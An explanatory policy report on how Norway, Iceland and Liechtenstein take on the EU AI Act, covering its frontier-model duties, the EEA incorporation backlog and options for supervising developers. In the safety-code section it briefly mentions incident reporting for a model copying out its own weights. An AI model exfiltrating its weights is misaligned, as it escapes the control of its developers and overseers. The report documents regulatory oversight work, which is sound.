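# What jurisdictions that adopt AI rules without writing them can do for safety

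## What is a regulatory taker, and what would count as leverage over frontier AI?

A regulatory taker is a jurisdiction that applies rules it had no vote in adopting, either because a treaty binds it or because it copies them. The phrase resembles "price taker" in economics, a firm too small to affect the market price. Many governments are in this position on artificial intelligence (AI), because the companies that matter most for safety are based in very few countries.

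Those companies are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In July 2025 a group of independent experts finished drafting the European Union's safety code for them. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the code. Their three examples of the most advanced models at the time came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American companies. Norway, Serbia and Brazil host none of these companies' headquarters and have no vote on the EU rules that bind them. They can still pass laws requiring developers to test their models, but whether those laws would lead any developer to run a test it would otherwise have skipped is a much harder question.

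### Three ways to become a taker

Norway takes EU rules because a treaty requires it to. The Agreement on the European Economic Area (EEA) gives Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein a place in the EU's single market without EU membership, and in return they adopt the EU laws that govern that market. Norway has no vote in the Council and elects no members of the European Parliament. EU legislators mark acts they consider relevant to the three states as "Text with EEA relevance", and both the AI Act and its 2026 amendment carry this label.

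Serbia adopts EU rules because it hopes to join the EU. A candidate has to bring its law into line with the EU's before accession, and the main penalty for delay is a slower accession. States that want easier access to the EU market without membership face a similar bargain. A candidate has no vote on the rules it adopts, but that is meant to be temporary.

No treaty obliged Brazil to take EU rules, but its legislators modelled their 2018 data-protection law on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A country that copies a law this way can drop or rewrite any clause, and its own authorities enforce the result. Norway has far less freedom over the text of an EU act, though its place in the single market gives it closer contact with the people who draft it.

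### What the AI Act requires, and of whom

The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, contains two easily confused sets of rules, one governing what people use AI for and the other governing the underlying general-purpose models.

The rules sort uses into four tiers. In the top tier, the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second tier covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (Danish Standards, 2026) summarises the duties on these uses as extensive requirements for documentation, risk management and control. Limited-risk systems have transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. Systems in the bottom tier, such as spell checkers, have no specific duties.

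The rules on models depend largely on how much computation went into training, measured in floating point operations (FLOP). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has "systemic risk". The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk.

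A provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against attack. These duties apply even if the provider releases the model as open source.

The threshold is a crude way to identify frontier models. The safety code's drafters warned that hundreds of models might pass it within a few years, and they urged the Commission to keep the duties aimed at the frontier. The Commission can also change the threshold itself, and a taker bound to follow the Act must then use the new one.

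The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies as well as European ones. Article 2, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that provider is established. The Commission interprets "placing on the market" to include access through a programming interface, a download or a cloud service. For AI systems, meaning the products that people operate, the Act also covers foreign providers and deployers whenever the system's output is used in the EU. A Californian firm that ranks job applicants for a Paris employer is therefore covered even if it never sells its software in Europe. This output rule does not extend to general-purpose models, whose providers are covered only if they place the model on the EU market.

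So the model duties depend on developers wanting European customers. That gives the EU, with some 450 million people, more leverage than Norway, which has fewer than six million.

### What the safety code adds

The Act states the systemic-risk duties in a few lines. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies the detail, including a cycle that a developer commits to complete before putting a model on the market.

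The developer first writes a framework that defines risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the current model has reached. The developer then identifies the risks, evaluates the model with state-of-the-art methods, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and compares the result with its tiers, leaving a safety margin. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards, restricts or withholds the model as necessary, and repeats the assessment.

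Before release, the developer also sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In it, the developer has to justify the decision to proceed and include all the evaluation results relevant to the risks. After release, outside evaluators normally get free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer has two days to file a first report if the model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights.

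This procedure is demanding, but its central weakness is that the developer both defines the tiers and judges whether its model has stayed within them. The AI Office can challenge that judgement, though it starts from the developer's own tiers.

Most of the large Western developers have signed the code. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and says xAI signed only the safety chapter. When the first list came out, TechInformed reported that Meta had not signed any of the code and that no China-based company was on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still meet its duties under the Act and show that it has another adequate way of doing so.

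The Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. It can request information, require access to a model for evaluation, order developers to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission says its preferred first step is technical dialogue with developers.

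### Which rules apply when

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. According to its preamble, late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance costlier than expected.

| Rules | Apply from | Effect of the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| The first eight banned practices | 2 February 2025 | None |
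| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | None |
| Commission's power to enforce the model duties | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New rule |
| Model duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | None |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from 2 August 2026 |
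| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2028 | Postponed from 2 August 2027 |

Legislators gave companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk uses but did not change the timetable for frontier models. This is awkward for takers, because national authorities have the most to do on high-risk uses.

Suppose the Act's high-risk rules applied in Norway today. A Norwegian authority could ask a bank in Bergen how its credit-scoring system works and order changes, because the bank has an address, staff and assets within reach. The authority would have no comparable hold over a developer in San Francisco deciding how long to test a model before release, and the Act in any case gives the supervision of model providers to the AI Office. Local firms that adapt a frontier model rarely count as model providers themselves. The Commission treats them as such only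 if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original, and a Norwegian start-up will almost never use that much. A taker can thus have real power over how its banks and employers use AI without having any over the companies that train the models.

### Leverage means a difference in what developers do

Leverage is the difference between what a frontier developer does after the taker acts and what it would have done had the taker done nothing. The relevant conduct is roughly what the safety code covers: what a developer tests, when it holds a model back, how well it guards the weights, what it reports and which outsiders it lets check its work.

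This is a stricter standard than compliance. If a developer already sends its safety report to the AI Office, and a taker then passes a law requiring the same tests and the same report, the developer can comply in full without changing anything. The taker then has no leverage. The law may still be worth having, for instance because it gives local people a right to complain, but it has not made the model safer.

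The comparison is also hard to draw because the baseline changes. EU legislators shifted the high-risk deadlines by twelve to sixteen months without a vote from any taker. If developers change their practices a few months after a taker legislates, the cause may well be a decision in Brussels or Washington. A taker that stops a rule from getting weaker also has leverage, even though nothing visibly changes.

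Assessing countries only one at a time would miss what a coalition can achieve. Suppose ten countries copy a rule, and developers would have adjusted their practice for any nine of them. The ten together caused the change, even though no single country was necessary for it.

And a change in conduct need not reduce risk. A developer might respond to a strict Norwegian rule by withholding its model from Norway. That counts as leverage, because the developer would not have done it otherwise. But if the danger is that someone uses the model to design a pathogen, Norwegians are no safer while the model remains on sale everywhere else. Safety requires a change to the model itself, or to the testing and security around it. Developers typically train a model once and sell it in many countries, so such a change can protect users everywhere. Changes to the service, such as an age check or a local privacy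 setting, can apply only in the country that requires them.

The same distinction appears in the best-known theory of how EU rules spread beyond the EU's borders. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for this spread. The effect is *de facto* when companies apply an EU rule worldwide because running two versions of a product costs more than running one, and *de jure* when foreign governments write the rule into their own law. In Bradford's account, the effect requires a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, consumers who cannot easily move out of the regulator's reach, and a product that is hard to split by country. The EU plausibly meets all five conditions for some technologies, but a small taker lacks the large market.

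CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the safety code may indicate the norms that will shape global expectations of frontier developers. Where the *de facto* effect is strong, developers already follow the EU rule everywhere, so a taker that adopts it adds little. A taker's adoption could matter more where the effect is weak, but the developer has already found it worthwhile to treat markets differently and may do so again. How far developers apply the EU's AI rules worldwide is an empirical question, but in either case a long list of countries with their own AI Acts would be poor evidence of leverage.

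A taker could still make a difference through six channels, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- It can shape a rule before adoption. The Act allows independent experts, academics and civil society groups to support the drafting of codes of practice, so a vote is not the only way in. The evidence would be a clause that binds developers and that the drafters would otherwise have left out.
- It can delay or alter a rule on its way into national law. The test is whether developers notice, and whether they respond with anything more than a later launch date.
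- It can enforce a rule, if the law leaves its authorities any power over the developer. A fine counts only if practice changes afterwards.
- It can copy a rule. Copying might add a second enforcer, or preserve a duty that the EU later repeals.
- It can bargain over trade. Larger partners usually set the conditions, so a taker would have to show that it won a term that reached developers.
- It can use powers of its own that no EU rule takes away. States buy software, license data centres and fund research, and some own shares in technology companies. Here the obstacle is substitution: a developer that dislikes one small state's terms can often find another customer or another site.

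## How does the AI Act become law in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and how far has it got?

In mid-November 2026, the AI Act was still not part of the EEA Agreement, more than two years after the EU adopted it. No authority in Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein could enforce the Act, and a company that did business only in those three countries had no duties under it. Norway's government had planned for the rules to apply from late summer 2026, but now hopes to put a bill before parliament in spring 2027.

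An EU regulation such as the AI Act takes effect in every member state without any national law. In the three EEA states that belong to the European Free Trade Association (the EEA EFTA states), a regulation must first pass through five steps, and the AI Act is still at the second.

### From Brussels to Oslo in five steps

Officials first judge whether an EU act is EEA-relevant. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act was not marked as EEA-relevant, and the Council added the label only in December 2022, according to a Norwegian ministry note in Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*. A Norwegian government working group concluded in autumn 2023 that the Act was relevant, though not all of it. The EEA Agreement excludes police and justice cooperation, border control, and foreign and security policy, so the ministry expected it not to cover the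 Act's provisions on criminal procedure and law enforcement. Some of those provisions may still apply in Norway through the Schengen rules on passport-free travel. The exceptions do not include the duties on frontier developers.

The three states then negotiate with the EU over adaptation text, the changes that make an act workable outside the EU. *Hvordan bør statsforvaltningen jobbe med å følge opp Eldring-utredningens anbefalinger* (Meinich, 2025), by a Norwegian legal official, divides these changes into horizontal, sectoral and specific ones. Horizontal adaptations apply to every act in the Agreement and make routine changes, such as extending "member states" to include Norway. Sectoral adaptations cover a whole field of law, and specific ones cover a single act.

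In December 2024 the ministry identified at least three places where the AI Act needs text of its own. One is the supervision of high-risk AI used by police, border guards and courts. The other two concern powers the Act gives to EU bodies, including the Commission's exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models. The hardest question in the negotiation is probably who should hold those powers in a state outside the EU.

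A state cannot use adaptation text to strengthen a rule it finds too weak. In the ministry's reading, Norway must adopt the regulation with no changes beyond the agreed adaptations. For example, it could not lower the computation threshold for systemic risk at this stage, or require developers to run an extra test.

Once the text is ready, the EEA Joint Committee, in which the EU and the three states meet, decides whether to make the act part of the Agreement, a step called incorporation. The committee works by consensus and the three states must take a common position, so any one of them can hold up an act for the other two. They agree on that position in EFTA's Standing Committee. Energi og Klima's *Liechtenstein får styre tempo i norsk klimapolitikk* points out that Liechtenstein, with some 40,000 inhabitants, has a veto there. The article also criticises the EFTA side for keeping its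 committees' attendance and agendas secret.

Most incorporations attract little attention. At one meeting on 5 June 2026, the Joint Committee incorporated 55 acts, most of them on food and animal feed, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June* (2026).

If a state's constitution requires parliament to consent to a decision, the state enters a reservation under Article 103 of the Agreement. The decision then takes effect once every such state has given notice that its parliament has agreed. If this takes more than six months, the decision applies provisionally unless a state objects. The Norwegian ministry intends to enter a reservation for the AI Act, because the Act requires changes to statutes and will affect budgets and the organisation of government.

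In practice, states often miss the deadline. According to the EEA Joint Committee (2026), 26 decisions were overdue on 15 April 2026, up from 19 the previous October. One of the slower cases is the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which bears on AI because it includes rules on mining protected works for data. The Joint Committee incorporated the directive in December 2023, but Iceland had still not given notice by May 2026.

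The last step is to make the Act part of national law. Article 7 of the Agreement requires a regulation to enter national law as it stands, whereas a directive lets each state choose the form. The draft Norwegian AI law of 2025 would therefore declare that the EU regulation applies as Norwegian law, according to *Høringssvar* (2025), the consultation reply from the technology association TEK Norge. Iceland also needs a statute, because Icelandic courts, like Norwegian ones, don't apply treaty rules directly. In Liechtenstein, an incorporated regulation applies without a statute repeating it, but the country still has to name authorities and give them powers.

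### Where the AI Act stands

Norway began early enough. In March 2025 the government promised to publish a draft law before the summer and have the law in force from late summer 2026, according to the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025). Karianne Tung, then the minister responsible, said this put Norway "on the same starting line as the rest of the EU". Even then, this overstated Norway's position, because the first bans had applied in the EU for almost two months.

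The government also chose the bodies that would run the system. Nkom, the communications authority, would coordinate supervision and act as the contact point for EU bodies. Norsk akkreditering, which already accredits technical inspectors, would do the same under the AI Act. A new centre called AI Norway, inside the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, would advise companies and offer a "sandbox" where they could develop and test AI systems.

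The Norwegian government sent the draft law out for comment on 30 June 2025, with a deadline of 30 September. It used the same consultation to propose ratifying the framework convention on AI from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. Norway's national human rights institution (NIM) supported both proposals in *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025).

Then the EU changed the text that Norway was preparing to adopt. By 2 August 2026, when the EU's transparency duties took effect, Norway's plan was behind schedule. Tung told the news agency NTB that the government would consult on the EU's changes in the autumn and aimed to present a bill in spring 2027, as reported in Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). She said progress depended on negotiations with the EU over adaptations and incorporation.

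The ministry opened the consultation on the Digital Omnibus changes on 30 October, but the consultation does not itself change any Norwegian rules. Torgeir Micaelsen, by then the minister, said the Omnibus changes would give businesses simpler requirements and more chances to test new products (Teige, 2026, *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway*).

According to the most recent official account, a ministry note of 12 November 2026 in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), the AI Act had not been incorporated and the government had not set a date for the Norwegian law. Spring 2027 is therefore only a target for a bill, which depends on an agreement with the EU that has no date.

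That note concerned a different act, a Commission regulation of July 2026 on how the Commission evaluates general-purpose models and fines their providers. Among other things, it sets out when the Commission can require a developer not to log the Commission's access to a model, so that the developer cannot follow the evaluation. The ministry considers this regulation EEA-relevant too, and has left any adaptations to the negotiation over the AI Act. The longer that negotiation lasts, the more there is to incorporate: the Act, the Omnibus that amended it, and a growing set of detailed rules under both. On 28 July 2026, the EU's Court of Justice received a request to interpret the Act, so it may settle part of the Act's meaning before the Act binds anyone in Norway.

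Iceland and Liechtenstein are in the same position as Norway, because a single Joint Committee decision covers all three. Either could pass its own AI law in the meantime, but it would be copying the EU by choice, and its companies would not gain the standing in the single market that incorporation brings. The Act would have applied directly in Iceland if the country had joined the EU, but Icelandic voters rejected further accession talks in late August 2026. The prime minister, Kristrún Frostadóttir, took the result to mean that most of the country was content with things as they were.

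### How long the queue is

On 8 April 2026, 595 EU acts were waiting for incorporation after their compliance date in the EU had passed. For 214 of them, the date had passed less than six months earlier, and the Joint Committee classes these as being in the early stages. For the other 381, it had passed six months or more earlier.

The total has changed little in recent years. It was 561 in October 2024, 610 in April 2025 (EEA Joint Committee, 2025, spring report) and 615 in October 2025 (EEA Joint Committee, 2025, autumn report). The committee correctly describes the latest figure as a decrease, but the age of the acts is less encouraging. Of the 610 acts in April 2025, 246 were recent and 364 were older. Over the following year, the number of recent acts fell by 32 and the number of older acts rose by 17, so the net decrease of 15 came entirely from acts that had only just fallen due.

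In May 2026 the older files still under discussion in the committee included a 2003 regulation on genetically modified food and a long list of energy laws. Several of these involve political objections as well as slow procedure. In November 2025 the EEA Council, the ministers who oversee the Agreement, acknowledged "important progress" but noted that the backlog remained high.

Euractiv's *Les pays de l'EEE dans le collimateur de Bruxelles pour leur retard* put the backlog in September 2026 at a record 671 acts, compared with 506 in 2014. The article does not specify which acts the figure includes, so the difference between 595 and 671 may reflect how the acts were counted more than any change since April.

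The two sides explain the delay differently. EFTA officials attribute it to the volume and complexity of EU law. Marit Schage Andria, who heads EFTA's internal market division, told a Brussels seminar that a transport law used to concern only transport, but a law today may cover several fields. She said EFTA had registered a record 807 new acts in 2025, compared with 300 to 400 a year a decade earlier. Meinich's figures show that the stock of EEA-relevant acts grew from 1,875 in 1992 to more than 14,000 in 2023.

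Nicolas von Lingen, who leads the Commission unit for the EEA countries, rejected the idea that some delay is inherent in the system. He said there is no mention of this in the Agreement, and he called the backlog a legal and political matter as well as a technical one. He has a good legal case, because the Agreement requires the Joint Committee to decide as closely as possible to the EU's own adoption, so that a rule can apply on both sides at the same time. But the three states can't finish negotiating over a text before the EU has finished writing it, so an act with a short transition period is likely to reach them late even if everyone works quickly.

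Neither explanation fits the AI Act very well. A limit on cadmium in food adds as much to the count as the AI Act does. Norwegian officials had identified the difficult adaptations by December 2024, and 20 months later the minister still said progress depended on the negotiations. The AI Act would probably still be waiting even if the Joint Committee cleared several hundred routine acts tomorrow.

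### Four digital laws compared

The GDPR reached the EEA EFTA states with hardly any delay. The table compares it with three later laws. The Data Governance Act covers the sharing of data, including data held by public bodies, and the Digital Services Act covers online platforms.

| Law | Adopted in the EU | Applied in the EU | Position in the EEA | Months since adoption | Months since application |
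|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | April 2016 | May 2018 | In force 20 July 2018 | 27 | 2 |
| Data Governance Act | May 2022 | September 2023 | Joint Committee decision in late 2025 | About 42, to the decision | About 26, to the decision |
| Digital Services Act | October 2022 | February 2024 (in full) | Apparently still waiting in May 2026 | 43, to May 2026 | 27, to May 2026 |
| AI Act | June 2024 | In stages from February 2025 | Not incorporated on 12 November 2026 | 29, to that date | 21 for the first bans, 15 for the model duties |

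The Data Governance Act figures stop at the Joint Committee's decision, so they understate the delay if any state needed parliamentary consent afterwards. The Digital Services Act entry is inferred from the Act's absence from the committee's list of important decisions for the half-year to May 2026.

Incorporating the GDPR took 27 months from its adoption, which was not especially fast, and the wait for the AI Act became longer than that only in September 2026. But the EU's timetable left less time for the AI Act. EU legislators gave companies two years to prepare for the GDPR, and the three states used nearly all of that time to negotiate. The AI Act's first bans applied less than eight months after adoption and its model duties less than fourteen months after, so incorporation at the GDPR's pace would still have missed both dates.

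The GDPR was also easier to fit into the Agreement. An earlier data-protection directive was already part of it, so the three states had data-protection authorities with years of experience. National authorities, not the Commission, enforce the GDPR against companies. The main institutional difficulty was that the European Data Protection Board can issue decisions that bind national authorities. The two sides resolved this by admitting the three states' authorities to the Board without a vote.

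Governments also had a strong reason to hurry. Under the GDPR, personal data moves freely within the EEA but can go to countries outside it only under certain conditions, and no Norwegian bank or airline wanted to be subject to those conditions. Norway's parliament therefore passed the new data-protection act and gave its consent before the Joint Committee adopted its decision on 6 July 2018. The decision took effect two weeks later.

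Norway could repeat that last move with the AI Act. If parliament passed the law and consented while the negotiation was still going on, the six months under Article 103 would add no delay. The other conditions are missing, because no earlier AI law is in the Agreement, the Commission supervises the model providers itself, and no flow of data or goods stops if the Act arrives late. If the Norwegian law took effect on 1 July 2027, which would require both a quick parliament and a quick agreement with the EU, the duties on model providers would already have applied in the EU for 23 months.

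### What is missing in the meantime

The clearest gap between the EU and Norway is in the AI Act's bans. An employer in Denmark may not use AI to read the emotions of its staff, except for medical or safety reasons. Funderud (2026) reported in *Nye KI-regler* that Norway's equivalent ban was not yet in force in October 2026. Norway also lacks the EU's fines for companies that break the bans, which can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

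Norwegians also lack the transparency rights that people in the EU gained in August 2026, such as the right to have deepfakes labelled. Digi.no confirmed that the new duties do not apply in Norway. Nkom formally has its role but has no powers under the AI Act.

Data-protection, criminal and copyright law still apply to AI in Norway during the delay, as Tung stressed when she announced it. For example, an employer that analyses the faces of its staff is processing personal data and has to justify this under the GDPR. The data-protection authority may therefore be able to stop some practices that the AI Act bans outright, though it would have to argue each case on its facts.

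The three states are not yet behind the EU on high-risk uses, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for those uses before they applied in the EU. The postponement also gives Norway a second chance to start on time, if its law is in force by late 2027.

Many Norwegian companies already have to comply, because the Act applies to foreign providers that sell in the EU. A recruitment-software firm in Trondheim with customers in Sweden has the same duties as its Swedish competitors, while a firm that sells only in Norway has none of them yet. Companies that sell in the EU have a reason to want the Norwegian law soon, because it would put their domestic rivals under the same rules.

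The gap makes very little difference to frontier developers. Those that offer their models in the EU must already meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models, and Norwegian customers who use the same models benefit from any testing done to meet those duties. The ministry did not expect the Commission's new evaluation procedure to have any significant effect in Norway, since few or no Norwegian companies provide general-purpose models. The Commission has also started enforcement without the three states. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Only the Commission can open such an inquiry under the Act, so Nkom could not have done so even if Norway had incorporated the Act on time.

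The one exception, hypothetical for now, is a developer that withholds a new model from the EU, perhaps to avoid or postpone the assessment, but sells it in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. That developer would have no duties under the Act. The three states have only about six million people between them, so a developer would have little reason to do this, but until the Act applies there, they could not use it to prevent the sale.

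## Who would supervise frontier developers in an EEA state?

Incorporating the AI Act would not settle who could stop such a sale. Under the Act, only the Commission supervises general-purpose models, and it normally has no power to give orders to companies in Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. The adaptation text has to provide a substitute, and that choice will determine who can read a frontier developer's safety documents.

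The difficulty comes from the EEA's two-pillar system, in which EU bodies supervise EU members and EFTA bodies supervise the three EEA EFTA states. The EFTA Surveillance Authority fills the Commission's role for those three states, and the EFTA Court hears challenges to its decisions. Norway's constitution lets parliament transfer powers, by a three-quarters majority, to an international organisation that Norway belongs to. Norway takes part in the EFTA bodies but not in the EU, so an order from the Authority is easier to defend in Norway than one from the Commission.

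Articles 88 to 93 of the Act give the Commission exclusive powers over models, which the AI Office exercises. The Office can demand documents, order changes, take complaints from companies that build on a model, and act on warnings from a panel of independent scientists. No national regulator in the EU has these powers, so Norway would give up nothing that Germany keeps. Unlike Germany, however, Norway has no vote on the law that created the supervisor.

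According to the Norwegian ministry's note on Europalov, adaptation text is also needed for the transfer of authority under Article 75, which covers AI systems that a developer builds on its own model.

### One request for documents, three templates

Suppose an intruder uses an American developer's model to break into a Norwegian hospital's records, and a regulator wants the developer's safety report and the results of its cyberattack tests. The developer has its European headquarters in Dublin and a small sales subsidiary in Oslo. If the hospital were in Denmark, the AI Office would write to the developer directly. For Norway, the negotiators can choose from three established templates for supervising the developer.

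**Financial supervision.** In 2014 the finance ministers of the EU and the three states agreed on a way to apply decisions by the EU's financial agencies in the EFTA pillar. One of those agencies, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), supervises some companies directly. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Decision of the EEA Joint Committee amending Annex IX (Financial services)* (2026) shows how the arrangement works. With the AI Office in ESMA's place, the hospital case would go as follows:

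1. The AI Office drafts the request, either on its own initiative or because the Authority asks for a draft.
2. The Authority adopts the request "without undue delay" and sends it to the developer.
3. The developer sends the documents to the Authority, which forwards them to the AI Office.
4. If the developer refuses, the AI Office hears its side and drafts a fine. The Authority imposes the fine, and the three states' Standing Committee decides where the money goes.
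5. The developer can challenge the decisions in the EFTA Court.

ESMA's version applies to companies established in an EFTA state, which would leave out a developer based in California. A closer precedent is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers the technology suppliers that banks depend on. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Decision of the EEA Joint Committee amending Annex IX (Financial services)* (2025) makes the Authority the overseer of critical suppliers from outside the EEA if they have a subsidiary in an EFTA state. The Oslo sales office would therefore be enough. The draft has no rule for a company with subsidiaries in both Oslo and Dublin, but it gives the Authority a place in the network where the overseers coordinate.

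This template would need some changes for AI. ESMA is an agency with its own board, whereas the AI Office is part of the Commission. The Authority, which exists as the Commission's counterpart, would therefore be signing letters that the Commission had drafted. The rules on crypto-assets offer a partial model because they pair the Authority with another EU institution, the European Central Bank. If the two disagree over certain opinions, either can ask for the dispute to go to the EEA Joint Committee, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be adopted* (2024).

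The same proposal describes the financial approach as going beyond "mere technical adaptations", so the Council, not just the Commission, must approve the EU's position. If the AI Act followed this template, it would probably need the same approval. That approval can come late. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) published the EU's position on ESMA's expanded powers in March 2026, more than six years after the EU adopted those powers.

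**Data protection.** Under the GDPR, the national authority in the country of a company's European headquarters normally leads the case. If the hospital case were a GDPR case, Norway's data-protection authority would refer it to its Irish counterpart, which would request the documents and draft a decision. Other authorities could object, and the European Data Protection Board would settle any dispute by a binding vote. Norway's authority can argue its case on the Board and have its position recorded, but it cannot vote. In urgent cases it can act alone for up to three months, as it did against Meta in 2023.

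This template would give a Norwegian regulator the most influence of the three, since the regulator could start a case and take part throughout. But it doesn't fit the AI Act's rules on models, because the Act has no lead national authority for developers and its board of national representatives only advises. Even if Nkom, Norway's communications authority, got a seat on that board, it might not see the safety report.

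In competition cases, the EFTA Surveillance Authority investigates and decides without a draft from another body. It can make unannounced inspections and impose fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). But only the Authority or the European Commission can handle a given case, not both. For many agreements between companies, which one does so depends on whether the companies earn at least a third of their EEA turnover in the three EFTA states. A frontier developer whose EEA sales were proportional to population would earn a little over 1% there.

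Under a similar rule for AI, the Commission would handle the hospital case and the Authority could comment. The Authority would handle a frontier case itself only if a developer sold in the three states and hardly anywhere else in Europe. The competition template would therefore leave nearly everything to the Commission, even though it looks like the most independent option for the three states.

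The financial template seems the most likely choice. The EU and the three states have already used it for technology suppliers, and some of its wording would carry over almost unchanged. For example, the AI Act and the ESMA draft both let a national court check whether an inspection is proportionate but not whether it is necessary. The main difference is that challenges go to the EU's Court of Justice under the AI Act and to the EFTA Court under the ESMA draft.

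The Council of the European Union's *Draft Decision of the EEA Joint Committee amending Annex XI* (2025) sets out a lighter version for messaging services that scan for child sexual abuse material. Providers registered in an EFTA state report to the Authority, which passes the information to the Commission. That could work for routine safety reports, but the Authority would do little more than forward them, and a developer registered in California would not report to it at all.

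In most cases the developer would also sell the model in the EU, so the AI Office could use its ordinary powers to get the documents whatever the EEA negotiators chose. The templates differ mainly in whether anyone in the EFTA pillar could prompt the AI Office's request or read the developer's response.

### What the Digital Omnibus moved to the AI Office

The transfer of authority has grown since the ministry made its assessment in December 2024. The 2024 Act gave the AI Office the powers of a national authority over systems that a developer builds on its own model. The Digital Omnibus made the AI Office the only supervisor of most of these systems and of some others. The new powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The table compares the original Act with the amended text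 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

| Matter | 2024 Act | After the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | AI Office only | AI Office only |
| A developer's own system, built on its own model | AI Office has the powers of a national authority | AI Office only, with exceptions |
| A system built on a model from another company in the same group | National authorities | AI Office only, with exceptions |
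| AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines | National authorities, unless the developer also made the model | AI Office only |
| Serious incidents involving high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises | Report goes to the authority where the incident happened | Report goes to the AI Office |
| Another company's system, built on a developer's model | National authorities | National authorities, unless it is part of a very large platform or search engine |

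The exceptions cover AI in products with their own EU safety laws, critical infrastructure, and certain uses by police, border authorities, courts and financial institutions. National authorities also still supervise most organisations that only use a system.

The EU legislators explain in the preamble, which the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) reproduces, that they wanted more coherent and effective supervision, and they point to the reach of these systems. The case for this is good when a developer sells one assistant to the whole continent, because 27 regulators could otherwise reach different conclusions about the same product.

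But the change in incident reporting could, oddly, bypass the authority in the country where the harm occurs. Suppose the developer sells its own recruitment tool, and it malfunctions in Bergen and unlawfully discriminates against hundreds of applicants. Under the 2024 rules, once incorporated, the developer would have reported this to the Norwegian authority. Now it would report to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the authority in the country where the developer or its legal representative is based. If the developer's representative is in Dublin, that is the Irish authority. The AI Office could still tell Nkom, but this clause does not require it to.

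The EEA negotiators also have to deal with the new inspection powers, which let AI Office staff enter business premises "located in the Union" and so do not cover premises in Oslo. The rule on very large platforms is a separate problem because it applies only to companies designated under the Digital Services Act. EFTA's *Factsheet* on that Act's audit rules lists them as still under scrutiny for incorporation. The three states may therefore have to settle part of that Act before they can apply the platform rule.

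### What Nkom could still do

Nkom's most useful power would be over companies that build on frontier models. In its consultation response, Nkom (2025) gives the example of a company that adapts a language model such as ChatGPT for a high-risk use. That company takes on the high-risk duties, so national authorities can supervise the underlying model indirectly. Under the ministry's proposal, Nkom would cover fields such as recruitment, education and essential services, while the data-protection and financial regulators would cover others.

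If a Norwegian company sold a hiring tool built on an American model, Nkom could ask the company how it tested the tool. The company might reply that only the developer knew how the model had been trained. Article 75 of the Act lets a national authority ask the AI Office to obtain information about the model if the authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system without it. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. This is probably the closest Nkom could come to a frontier developer's files, but it will be of little use before December 2027, when the duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment begin.

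The Omnibus adds a procedure for systems that the AI Office supervises itself. A national authority with good reason to suspect a breach can send the AI Office a request setting out the facts and the provisions involved. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, saying that it will act or explaining why it won't. If it acts, it must keep the national authority informed.

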